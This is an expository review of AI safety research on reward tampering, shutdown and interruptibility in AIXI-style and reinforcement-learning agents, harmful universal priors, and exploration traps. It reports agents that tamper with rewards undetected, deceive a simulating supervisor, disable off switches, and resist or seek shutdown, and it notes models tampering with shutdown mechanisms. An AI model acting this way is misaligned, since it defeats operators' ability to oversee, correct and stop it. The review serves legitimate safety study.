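Everitt, Lea and Hutter, in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, conclude that cross-checking "drastically" reduces the incentive to corrupt reward. Everitt and Hutter are more cautious in their 2018 report, which considers agents that learn from their whole history, as AIXI does. They state informally that such an agent could infer the true utility function from rich enough decoupled data, but the proof they cite is for finite processes.

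Everitt and Hutter also doubt that decoupled data would always be enough. The reward predictor might at first penalise an agent for sending it false data, but if the agent did so systematically for long enough, the predictor could eventually learn to give high rewards. A far-sighted agent might accept the early penalties. Making the predictor learn more slowly would help to prevent this, but would also make it slower to respond to genuine corrections. Everitt and Hutter imagine an AI that governs a city using feedback from a website and discovers that it can submit unlimited feedback itself. It soon approves all its own actions, including its submission of feedback. It is not yet known how much independent data would prevent this.

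### Decoupled approval in deep learning

Decoupling can also work without a majority vote if the corruption has a particular form. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a supervisor scores how good an action is, including its long-term consequences. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected score, without planning ahead. At each step, it draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to score the other, and the score affects only how likely the agent is to choose the action it asked about.

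Suppose that the supervisor gives 1 for working and 0 for pressing a button, and that pressing the button adds 10 to the next score the agent receives. An ordinary agent is scored on the action it has just taken, so it gets 1 for working and 10 for pressing the button, and learns to press it. Under decoupled approval, the agent may be scored on a different action from the one it took, so a press adds 10 to the score of whichever action is being evaluated. Working then gets 11 instead of 1 and pressing gets 10 instead of 0, so working stays one point ahead whether or not the button is pressed.

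Uesato and colleagues prove that if tampering adds the same amount to every answer, it does not change the agent's expected learning step. They also prove that a version based on Q-learning eventually ranks actions as the supervisor does. The assumption is strong, and they think it fails in many real settings. For example, it rules out an action that raises only its own score, or one that replaces every score with the same number. The Q-learning proof also covers only agents that store a separate value for each state and action, not neural networks.

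They then tested neural networks in a three-dimensional game where the agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks encodes the feedback, so the agent can change its score by pushing a block.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval without decoupling | 18% | 13.4 |
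| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary learning from a reward it cannot corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The approval figures are for the better of two learning methods. The last row suggests that the rate of accidental tampering is roughly 6 per cent. The agent learned to evade the detector by moving each block a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes.

Most of the improvement came from approval without planning ahead, which on its own reduced tampering from 78 to 18 per cent. Such an agent tampers when it comes across the blocks but doesn't go looking for them. The supervisor was also unrealistically good, because its scores came from a network that had been trained on the true rewards. *MONA* (2025) develops the short-sighted part of the approach. It relies on an overseer's judgement of future consequences to prevent multi-step reward hacking, and leaves single-step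 hacking to other methods.

### Corrupted reward in language models

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested language models on text versions of small grid tasks that have both an observed reward and a hidden reward reflecting the intended goal. In one task, the agent should water tomatoes but can also step on a tile that makes them all appear watered. GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 13.3 and a hidden reward of 3.4, while one version of Qwen3 scored 5.0 on both. The prompts didn't explain the goal or the reward, so the gap doesn't prove that GPT-5-mini was trying to maximise reward. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models directly on some of the tasks, observed reward rose but hidden reward didn't improve and sometimes fell. They attribute this to the models settling on a rewarding strategy before they discovered a safer one.

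Other recent work makes assumptions similar to those in the 2017 paper. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) lets an adversary reverse people's judgements, but only a limited number of times, and the learner knows the limit in advance. This limits the number of corrupt labels rather than corrupt states.

Two recent papers also renew the case for milder optimisation. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) studies models that maximise an imperfect reward while paying a penalty for departing from their original behaviour. As the penalty shrinks, the effect of the reward's errors grows exponentially. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) considers systems that generate several answers and choose the one that a learned reward model scores highest. It subtracts a term for uncertainty from each score, so an unfamiliar answer needs a higher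 original score to be chosen. Unlike quantilisation, this requires a usable estimate of where the reward is unreliable.

*Signed RL Environments* (2026) tries to build something like the safe states that the 2017 paper assumes. An agent that runs commands on a computer might edit the tests that determine its reward, or report a check that it never ran. The system records each action with a digital signature that the agent can't forge. A separate program with no network connection then checks the record against the task's requirements and gives a reward of 1 only if the agent has met them all. This protects the evidence, but the designers still have to list the right requirements.

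## Death, shutdown and interruption

An agent that has taken over its reward signal stops collecting reward when someone switches it off, so it has a reason to resist shutdown. AIXI's formula has no explicit term for shutdown, but its mixture ξ is a semimeasure, meaning its probabilities can sum to less than one. The missing probability can represent the chance that no further percept arrives.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, took this reading literally and worked out how it affects the agent's behaviour. After a history h and an action a, they define the probability of death in an environment ν as

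$$L_\nu(h,a)=1-\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid h,a)$$

If the next percept never comes, the agent's policy has no input, so the agent never acts again. Death in this sense covers any permanent end to experience, whether the agent falls off a cliff or an operator shuts it down permanently. If operators switch the agent off at night and on again in the morning, it doesn't die, because its history continues with the next percept.

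### Why death has a value of zero

Death could also be defined as a state that the agent can never leave, in which it receives the same percept for ever. Martin and colleagues prove that each policy has the same value under both definitions if the reward in the death state is 0, because neither a future without percepts nor an endless series of zero rewards adds anything to the expected sum of rewards. An agent whose percepts stop at death therefore plans as if death had a reward of 0, even though no one specified that reward.

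The proof uses Leike and Hutter's revised value function. AIXI's original definition would assign no value to an action that gives a reward of 1 and then ends the environment.

### Shifting the rewards

In ordinary reinforcement learning with an unlimited future, designers can subtract the same amount from every reward without changing what the agent does. This isn't true if the agent can die, because the subtraction doesn't change the value of death.

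Suppose a robot with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 has three options. It can sort boxes, which is safe and gives a reward of 0.5 per step. It can work in a mine, which gives 0.8 per step but carries a 10 per cent chance of death at each step, before the robot receives that step's reward. It can also destroy itself. On the second scale below, the designers have subtracted 1 from every reward.

| Option | Discounted share of the future spent alive | Value, rewards from 0 to 1 | Value, rewards from −1 to 0 |
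|---|---|---|---|
| Sort boxes | 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Work in the mine | 0.47 | 0.38 | −0.09 |
| Self-destruct | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reward for a step of mining is 0.3 higher than for a step of sorting on both scales, so both scales rank outcomes the same way when the agent stays alive. But the subtraction has reversed the order of the three options. Subtracting c from each reward changes a policy's value from V to V − cD, where D is the share of the future the agent spends alive. Every value falls by the same amount if the agent cannot die, because D is then 1 for every policy. When death is possible, the policies that keep the agent alive longest lose the most value.

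If the designers subtract less than about 0.23, the robot still sorts boxes. Between 0.23 and 0.8, it takes the risk of working in the mine, and above 0.8 it destroys itself.

Martin and colleagues prove results for the two extreme cases, assuming the agent knows the true environment. If no reward is negative, the agent never takes an action that is certain to kill it at once, provided some other action has a positive value. If every reward is negative, the agent takes such a fatal action whenever one is available. Both results follow because certain death has a value of exactly 0, which is below any positive value and above any negative one.

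### Why the agent grows confident that it will survive

AIXI doesn't know the true environment, so it has to estimate how likely it is to die. Suppose an agent gives 80 per cent of its weight to a risky environment, in which each step carries a 10 per cent chance of death. The other 20 per cent goes to a safe environment that produces the same percepts in the same proportions. Each step the agent survives multiplies the odds in favour of the risky environment by 0.9. After 30 steps, the risky environment's weight has fallen from 80 to about 15 per cent, and the agent's estimated chance of dying at the next step has fallen from 8 to under 1.5 per cent.

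If the risky environment is the true one, the agent's chance of dying at each step is still 10 per cent. Only the agent's death could be evidence for the risky environment, and the agent can't learn from that. Of 100 such agents, about four survive all 30 steps, and those four underestimate their risk of dying.

Martin and colleagues prove that the weight of a risky true environment never rises relative to that of its safe counterpart. If AIXI uses the universal prior and the true environment is computable, its estimate of its chance of dying converges to zero, however dangerous the environment is.

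The limit covers only the actions that the agent takes. In another example, one action is always safe and the other is to jump off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so its history contains no evidence about whether jumping would kill it, and it may keep believing that jumping is fatal.

This growing confidence is of little practical use for controlling an agent. It could remove the agent's fear of an off switch, but not if the operators would press the switch only when the agent disobeyed. In that case, as with the cliff, an agent that obeys learns nothing about what they would do, and it can believe indefinitely that disobedience is fatal. The agent would also become overconfident about every other danger it regularly survives, which would be a defect in a machine that has to judge risks to itself.

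### Suicide as a safeguard

Martin and colleagues see more promise in using the choice of reward scale as a tripwire, a mechanism that shuts a system down when it shows signs of dangerous ability. Designers usually have to specify what triggers a tripwire, and a capable agent may find a way around that condition. An agent with negative rewards needs no such condition, because it would end its own existence once it was competent enough, instead of improving itself towards superintelligence.

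They call the proposal tentative, and admit that a suicidal agent is dangerous and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself would be hard. The agent would also do useful work only until it found that way. Its motive to die depends on a mathematical convention. If the designers rescaled the agent's probabilities to add up to one, no probability would be missing, so the agent would have no death to seek unless the designers explicitly added a death state.

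In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) defend a similar idea that doesn't rely on semimeasures. They propose AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down, partly because such AIs would act as tripwires for dangerous capabilities. They argue that their proposal can overcome the objection that these AIs would manipulate people into shutting them down.

An agent that neither resists shutdown nor seeks it would be better, but this is hard to arrange by adjusting rewards. The robot in the example is indifferent between its best life and death only if the designers subtract exactly 0.8. If the mine then gave slightly more reward, the robot would avoid death, and if it gave slightly less, the robot would seek it. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves theorems that suggest the difficulty is general. Agents that meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to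 prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they must give up something they value to do so.

### Missing probability as ignorance

The results on death depend on reading the missing probability as the chance that experience ends. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write that they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match that chance. No algorithm can identify and remove every program that stops producing output, so the mixture contains such programs. When one of them stops, this may mean only that its predictions have ended, and the world may continue.

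Wyeth and Hutter replace AIXI's total reward with a utility function over whole histories, so it matters how they interpret a program that stops after predicting only the first part of a history. If stopping means death, the designers must decide how much utility each unfinished history has. If it means ignorance, the history continues, but the program does not predict how.

On the second reading, a semimeasure ν stands for a whole set of probability distributions, called its core. The core contains every distribution that gives each event at least the probability that ν gives it. The missing probability can go to any continuation. A pessimistic agent values a policy at the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the core allows. For semimeasures of this kind, that number equals the Choquet integral, which for a utility u that is never negative is

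$$\oint u\,d\nu=\int_0^\infty \nu(u\ge b)\,db=\min_{p\,\in\,\mathrm{core}(\nu)}\mathbb{E}_p[u]$$

Suppose an action leads either to a good outcome with utility 1 or a poor one with utility 0.4. The agent's semimeasure gives the good outcome a probability of 0.5 and the poor one 0.3, so 0.2 of the probability is missing.

| Treatment of the missing 0.2 | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with utility 0 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 | 0.62 |
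| Ignorance, assuming the worst | 0.5 × 1 + (0.3 + 0.2) × 0.4 | 0.70 |
| Rescale the other probabilities | 0.62 / 0.8 | 0.775 |

The integral adds up layers of utility. The agent is certain to get at least 0.4 and has a probability of at least 0.5 of getting another 0.6, so the integral is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70.

Shifting all utilities by a constant doesn't change the pessimistic agent's preferences. Every distribution in the core adds up to one, so subtracting 1 from every utility lowers the value of every option by 1. Suppose the agent can choose between the gamble and a certain 0.65. On the death reading, the gamble is worth 0.62, so the agent prefers the certain option. After the subtraction, the gamble is worth −0.18 and the certain option −0.35, so it prefers the gamble. The pessimistic agent prefers the gamble both times. If rewards run from −1 to 0, the pessimistic agent treats the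 unknown part of the future as a reward of −1 at every step, so it has no motive to seek it.

The two readings agree when rewards range from 0 to 1. Wyeth and Hutter prove that AIXI's usual value function is a Choquet integral if no reward is negative and 0 is a possible reward. The worst continuation is then a reward of 0 forever, which is equivalent to death.

The readings can disagree if 0 isn't a possible reward. In an environment that Wyeth and Hutter call "perilous", action 1 gives a reward of 1, and action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has an even chance of stopping the percepts before the reward arrives. The discount halves at each step, starting from 1/2. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. On the death reading, always taking action 2 is worth 2/3, so the agent takes action 1. The pessimistic reading doesn't count death among the possibilities, so the worst that can follow is a reward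 of 1 at every step. Always taking action 2 is then worth 4/3, so the agent takes action 2.

Wyeth and Hutter also show that the pessimistic value is easier to compute in one respect. The pessimistic value of a policy is lower semicomputable if the semimeasure is lower semicomputable and the utility function is non-negative, continuous and lower semicomputable. This means that a program can print rising estimates that approach the value, even if nobody can tell how close they are. The same holds for the value of the best policy. On the death reading, the usual value function is generally not lower semicomputable when rewards can be negative.

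The new result has little practical benefit because a program could already settle on actions within a small margin of the best, and the result doesn't improve on that. It can, however, help to prove that the approximation AIXI*tl* converges.

Continuity of the utility function means, roughly, that events make less and less difference to utility the further in the future they are. Without continuity there may be no best policy, because an agent may always gain by delaying a reward one more step, yet never receive the reward if it delays forever.

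Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory and point out that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism. In his post *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth describes the work as an early conference paper without complete proofs.

### Interruptions that the agent doesn't learn to avoid

Operators mostly use an off switch to stop a robot temporarily, for example to move it out of danger before letting it continue. The worry is that the robot will learn from these interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. This lowers the average reward for carrying boxes to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors,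 even though its designers would rather it brought in the boxes from outside.

Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy instead of an event in its environment. The signal comes from outside, unlike in designs where the agent itself decides to hand control to a mentor. If π is the agent's own policy and π^INT is the one it must follow when interrupted, its actual behaviour is

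$$\pi_\theta(a\mid h)=\theta_t I(h)\,\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}(a\mid h)+\big(1-\theta_t I(h)\big)\,\pi(a\mid h)$$

I(h) is 1 if the agent should be interrupted after history h, for example because someone has pressed the button, and 0 if not. Values in between are also possible. θₜ is the probability that the button works. It starts below 1, because constant interruptions could stop the agent from ever exploring some situations, and rises towards 1 over time.

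The agent is safely interruptible if interruptions leave no lasting bias in its own policy. Let π* be the best policy for a world without interruptions, and let h be the history that the agent has produced with interruptions. The strong version of the definition requires that

$$V^{\pi^*}_\mu(h)-V^{\pi}_\mu(h)\to 0$$

as time goes on, where both values assume that no further interruption will occur. The weak version requires this only on average over time. In the words of *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test tasks, the aim is agents that "neither seek nor avoid interruptions". Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have already given the agent the correct reward function.

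An agent that maximizes reward while taking interruptions into account doesn't meet the definition of safe interruptibility. Orseau and Armstrong prove this with an example that has two states and a discount factor of γ = 0.5. The agent can move back and forth between the states for a reward of 1 per step, or stay in the first for 0.9 per step. In the second state, an interruption forces it to take an action that pays 0. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If interruptions succeed at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75, so the agent stays forever in the first state, where nobody can interrupt it.

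### Why Q-learning qualifies and Sarsa does not

Sarsa is another standard method that, like Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each action in each state. After each step, both move the old estimate towards a target made up of the reward r and the discounted value of the next state s′:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\qquad\qquad\text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a_{\text{next}})$$

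Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong sense. Q-learning computes its learning target from the best action available in the next state, whether or not the agent takes it. An interruption changes what the agent does next but not which action is best, so it doesn't affect the target. The proof covers finite Markov decision processes in which the agent can get from any state to any other, and it requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often.

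Sarsa uses the action the agent takes next, even when an interruption forces that action. It therefore learns the value of its policy with the interruptions included, and in the two-state example it learns to stay where the button has no effect. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by calculating the target with an action drawn from the agent's own policy, even when an interruption has forced a different one.

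*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the Q-learning result to any change between the action an agent selects and the action it carries out. The paper also reports tests of four algorithms on three small tasks. In the first, the agent can disable an off switch on its way to a goal. In the second, it can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions are random. In the third, a supervisor first simulates the agent's behavior, and stops the real task if the simulated agent exploits a flaw in the reward.

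| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? | With a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Tries to exploit the flaw and gets caught |
| Sarsa with the fix | No | Yes | Tries to exploit the flaw and gets caught |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No | Avoids the real task and exploits the simulation |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No | Behaves well in the simulation, then exploits the real task |

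Evolution strategies try variations of a whole policy and keep those that get the most reward. On the third task, this method found the policy with the highest reward, which was to deceive the supervisor. The algorithms that left the off switch alone did so because they ignore changes to their actions, and they failed to avoid the whisky for the same reason. Langlois and Everitt note that an algorithm can get both tasks right only if the designers can choose which changes it treats as part of the environment.

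### A safely interruptible universal agent

Orseau and Armstrong also wanted a result for agents as general as AIXI. AIXI itself is unsuitable because it may explore too little to approach optimal behaviour, even without interruptions. They instead used an agent that Lattimore and Hutter designed in 2011 for all computable deterministic environments. This agent keeps a list of possible environments and follows the best policy for the first one that fits its history. It occasionally acts at random for a while to test whether that environment is the true one.

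Orseau and Armstrong made the random periods more frequent, and proved that the agent is then safely interruptible in the weak sense. The agent has to explore often enough to get infinitely many long periods without interruption, in which it can rule out false environments that would reduce its reward. It also has to explore rarely enough that the random actions don't lower its average value in the limit. A random period begins at step t with probability about 1/(2√t) and lasts about log t steps, so the share of time spent exploring shrinks towards zero.

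In the proof, the button works at step t with probability 1 − 1/log(t + 1). With natural logarithms, it fails about 7 per cent of the time after a million steps and about 5 per cent after a billion. Orseau and Armstrong ask whether the probability that it works could rise faster without losing the guarantee.

### Agents that foresee the interruption

They present the theorem as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent would resist being shut down. The theorem shows that great generality and learning ability don't by themselves lead to resistance. But the guarantee holds because the agent plans as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, however often people interrupt it. Everitt and colleagues describe this as optimising a hypothetical objective. An agent that predicts interruptions correctly and maximises the reward it will really get will plan around those interruptions,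 like the agent in the two-state example.

In *Interruptibility* on GreaterWrong, Yudkowsky objects that safe interruptibility changes only what an agent learns after an interruption. He argues that it doesn't help with an agent that has never been switched off but works out that it must keep running to achieve its goal. Such an agent, he adds, would also have no reason to preserve the code that makes it interruptible.

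In Orseau and Armstrong's model, the button and the rule that obeys it are part of the agent, so nothing the agent does in its environment can break them. On a real robot, the receiver for the stop signal is a physical part that the robot could observe and damage. The theorem doesn't cover a robot that learns from experience that this part interrupts its plans. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which tests how AI models respond to shutdown requests, cites evidence that some current models tamper with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

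Another approach is to compensate the agent for the reward it loses. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, consider an agent whose operators will replace its reward function. If the agent expects a further 5 units of reward under the old function and 2 under the new one, it receives a corrective reward of 3 when the change happens. It then has nothing to gain by preventing or causing the change. This works even if the agent foresees the change, but Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that the method isn't stable, because the agent would lose nothing by deleting the corrective reward. They also distinguish indifference from corrigibility, in which an agent helps people to correct it.

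Sometimes people want the agent to plan around an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a robot that its operators stop for an hour every night at 2 a.m. The robot shouldn't resist, but it should avoid leaving a job half done when it is stopped. An agent that acts as if no interruption will ever come can't prepare for one. They think scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

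## How the choice of prior and exploration can lead AIXI into traps

AIXI can sensibly believe that jumping off a cliff is fatal without ever testing it. But it can also believe that a harmless action is fatal, and because it then avoids that action, its experience will never correct the belief. Whether AIXI starts with such beliefs depends on its universal prior, which differs for each universal Turing machine.

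For pure prediction, switching machines changes the length of every shortest program by at most a constant, so the bound on the number of errors also changes by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no comparable protection against a bad choice of machine.

### A safe action and an untried one

Suppose an agent has two buttons. It knows that the left one gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. It has never pressed the right one, which would in fact give a reward of 1 at every step. The agent assigns a probability of 0.4 to this and 0.6 to the right button leading to "hell", Leike and Hutter's word for a reward of 0 forever, whatever the agent does next.

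Pressing the right button then has an expected value of 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 from the left button, so the agent presses the left one. The left button gives the same reward in both environments, so after a million steps the agent still assigns hell a probability of 0.6 and has received half the reward it could have had.

The agent tries the right button only if it gives hell a probability below 50 per cent, however much it cares about the future. Hell is permanent, so the discount factor drops out of the calculation. If the agent would lose only one step's reward by pressing a useless right button, it could go back to the left button afterwards. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, it would then try the right button unless it was about 99 per cent sure that the button was useless.

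### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter build this kind of fear into a universal prior, and they can do it for any policy that a program can compute. The construction has three steps:

1. Take an ordinary universal mixture ξ and a computable policy π, such as "do nothing".
2. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent does what π would do. The first time the agent does anything else, ν sends it to hell. Since π is computable, ν belongs to the class of environments that AIXI considers.
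3. Choose a small positive number ε and mix the two:

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

The result, ξ′, is also a universal mixture, because it contains ξ and so gives every environment some weight. Leike and Hutter call its prior dogmatic.

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ assign the same probability to every percept, so their normalised weights stay at 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ. Departing from π earns nothing if ν is right and at most 1 if ξ is right, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. This proves the theorem that, as long as ξ gives π a value above ε, the only optimal action for AIXI is the one π prescribes. With ε = 0.01, the agent follows π as long as it expects doing so to earn more than 1 per cent of the maximum reward.

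This can make AIXI do worse than random guessing. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted binary digit, π might be a policy that gets one digit in three right. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior always follows π, while random guessing would be right half the time. But an agent that maximizes only the next reward does learn to predict, because the threat of hell doesn't affect its choices. And if the class contains only Markov decision processes in which the agent can get from any state to any other, an agent that looks further and further ahead over time eventually acts optimally whatever its prior.

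Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior" for an agent with a finite lifetime. The machine that defines this prior scrambles the agent's actions with random digits before they reach the environment, so every policy has the same value. Leike adds a third example, the Gödel prior, which prevents the approximation AIXI*tl* from taking any action.

It is hard to say what is wrong with such a machine, even if nobody would choose it. Hutter had suggested requiring that the chosen machine and some reference machine can each simulate the other with a short program. But the dogmatic machine needs only about 7 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs when ε = 0.01. Simulation in the other direction takes more bits because it requires a description of π, but a policy like "do nothing" has a short description. The requirement also leaves open which reference machine to use. In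 2010 Markus Müller tried to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that this procedure doesn't settle on any answer.

*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) draws the partial lesson that a class of "natural" machines can't allow arbitrary weights on environments. Sterkenburg doubts that the search for such a class can fully succeed, because a prior expresses assumptions about the world that have no absolute justification.

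### What remains of AIXI's optimality

AIXI still has the highest expected reward of any agent, averaged over all computable environments weighted by its own prior. The same kind of weighted average defines the Legg–Hutter score, a formal measure of intelligence. Leike and Hutter prove that an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the score is calculated with a different universal prior. Conversely, any computable policy, even one that does nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum under some universal prior.

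Pareto optimality doesn't depend on the prior, but every policy is Pareto optimal. To see why, take any policy π and suppose that another policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one. The two policies must choose different actions after some history. Now consider a "buddy environment" for π, which replays this history and then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes π's action, and 0 forever if it takes any other. This environment is computable even if π isn't, because its program needs to store only one finite history and one action. The other policy does worse than π there, which contradicts the assumption.

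Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI has no non-trivial optimality property that is independent of the choice of universal Turing machine. AIXI still learns to predict the rewards of the actions it takes, because the theorem showing this holds for every universal prior.

The result also weakens the warnings about AIXI, because an AIXI that is dogmatic about a harmless policy won't take over its reward signal while that policy yields a reward above ε. Designers could in principle use this as a safeguard, but they would first have to write the harmless policy as a program, and if that program was also useful, they could run it without AIXI.

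A prior can also be too optimistic. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tested agents on a choice in which one option offered high reward but concealed a trap. Bayesian agents whose prior wrongly treated the world as mostly safe chose the trapped option repeatedly and had high rates of catastrophe. An agent that judged each option by its worst expected reward over a set of hypotheses avoided this, but lost considerably more reward than the others when the world was fairly safe.

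### Agents that never stop exploring

AIXI can permanently miss out on higher rewards even if its prior contains no threat of hell. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example with a discount factor of 0.9. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 either gives 0 until some unknown step i and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent's prior puts half its weight on action 1 giving 0 forever and spreads the rest over the possible values of i, with less weight on later ones.

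At the start, trying action 1 once is worth 0.5875, so the agent should explore. If it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets no reward, the probability of "never" rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth less than 0.46, while action 0 is worth 0.5, and waiting doesn't change this. The agent never tries action 1 again, so if the action starts to give reward at step 200, the agent won't find out.

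A policy is asymptotically optimal if this kind of loss disappears in the limit in every environment of the class. If V* is the value of the best policy from the agent's present situation, the requirement is

$$V^{*}_{\mu}(h)-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h)\to 0$$

as the history h gets longer, for every environment μ. Strong asymptotic optimality requires this with probability one. Weak asymptotic optimality requires it only for the average of the gap over time, so the agent may keep making mistakes as long as they become rare. Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI doesn't meet even the weak standard in the class of all computable environments.

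*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) shows that a Bayesian agent can do better than AIXI by choosing its actions differently. AIXI averages over all the environments it considers possible. Thompson sampling instead draws one environment at random from the posterior and follows the best policy for it until most of the discount weight has passed, then draws again.

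With the two buttons, the agent has a 40 per cent chance on each draw of picking the environment where the right button is good, and then it presses that button. The weights don't change until this happens, so the probability that the agent has pressed the right button within ten draws is above 99 per cent. The general argument is similar. The true environment keeps some posterior weight, so the agent draws it again and again and becomes familiar with the best policy. If a higher reward is available in a false environment, the agent eventually draws that one too, tries to get the reward and finds that the environment is false.

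The theorem is that the expected gap between the best value and the agent's value goes to zero for any true environment in the class. This is asymptotic optimality "in mean". The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so the gap may still be large at any given time. Another agent, Lattimore's BayesExp, is weakly asymptotically optimal, and a later one, Inq, is strongly asymptotically optimal with geometric discounting. Both explore in bursts, as a knowledge-seeking agent would. Occasional random actions aren't enough, because the environment may have features that appear too rarely for the agent to detect.

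The definition compares the agent with the best policy from its current situation onward. In hell every policy earns 0, so an agent that has fallen in counts as optimal from then on. Regret is a stricter measure because it compares the agent with what it could have earned from the beginning. Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling's average regret falls to zero, but only in environments where the agent can recover from its mistakes. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) notes that most algorithms with regret guarantees rely on an assumption like this, which allows them to ignore risk and try everything. It develops a cautious learner for a simpler setting where mistakes can be irreparable.

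### Why enough exploration is fatal

Cohen and colleagues prove that an asymptotically optimal agent can't avoid the traps in dangerous environments. Their theorem covers any event E that the agent's history can record. E is accessible infinitely often if a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which following some computable policy for a fixed number of steps would cause E with at least some fixed probability. If the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability one E either happens or stops being accessible. A slightly weaker version holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents.

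If E is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. A chess program is no worse for being unable to destroy itself, but a person or an autopilot would have to lose most of their abilities to reach that state.

The proof first shows that the agent takes every course of action infinitely often if it keeps getting the chance. Suppose that it takes some course of action, such as driving towards a cliff edge for ten seconds, only three times despite having endless chances. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the real one until the agent does this a fourth time, and then gives the maximum reward forever. This environment is computable, so the agent has to do well there too. But the agent never drives towards the edge a fourth time, so it sees the same things in both environments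 and acts the same way. In the second one it passes up a value of 1 forever, which contradicts asymptotic optimality.

If each attempt has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is less than 0.7 per cent, and its chance of surviving infinitely many is zero.

The argument needs one assumption about the real world, which Cohen and colleagues call No Heaven: no course of action has a value that approaches the maximum. Without it, an agent already receiving nearly maximal reward would have little to gain from exploring further. The assumption allows occasional maximal rewards, and the asymptotically optimal agents designed so far try everything even if the assumption is false. The requirement that the agent be optimal in every computable environment matters more, because the proof uses environments that nobody believes are real. The theorem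 is also asymptotic, so it doesn't determine whether the agent destroys itself on the first day or after a trillion years.

The theorem also applies when E is an accident that harms people nearby rather than the agent's own destruction, provided the agent's history would show the accident.

As a child, one of the paper's authors wondered whether he could fly by leaping from somewhere high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal. An asymptotically optimal agent would have had to jump to find out. Cohen and colleagues think it is reasonable by comparison for AIXI to stop exploring, though this leaves the agent with whatever errors its prior contained. To avoid both problems, they propose letting a trusted mentor do the exploring, as *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) also does.

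### Is the universal prior malign?

Leike and Hutter constructed their priors deliberately, but in 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that an ordinary universal prior may already contain something as harmful. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) sets out the argument step by step.

The universal prior doesn't take into account how long a program takes to run, so even a very short program can simulate a whole universe. Xu's example is the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to a simple rule. Xu guesses that 16 bytes might be enough for the rule, a starting pattern from which intelligent life could develop, and an instruction about which cell to print.

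The inhabitants of such a universe might work out that it runs on a short program. They might then reason that people elsewhere use the universal prior to make important decisions, and that what their own universe prints has some influence on those people's predictions. If they wanted to use that influence, they could make the printed cells match what one of these decision-makers observes. Their program would gain weight with every correct prediction. At a crucial moment, they could print something false that led to a decision they preferred.

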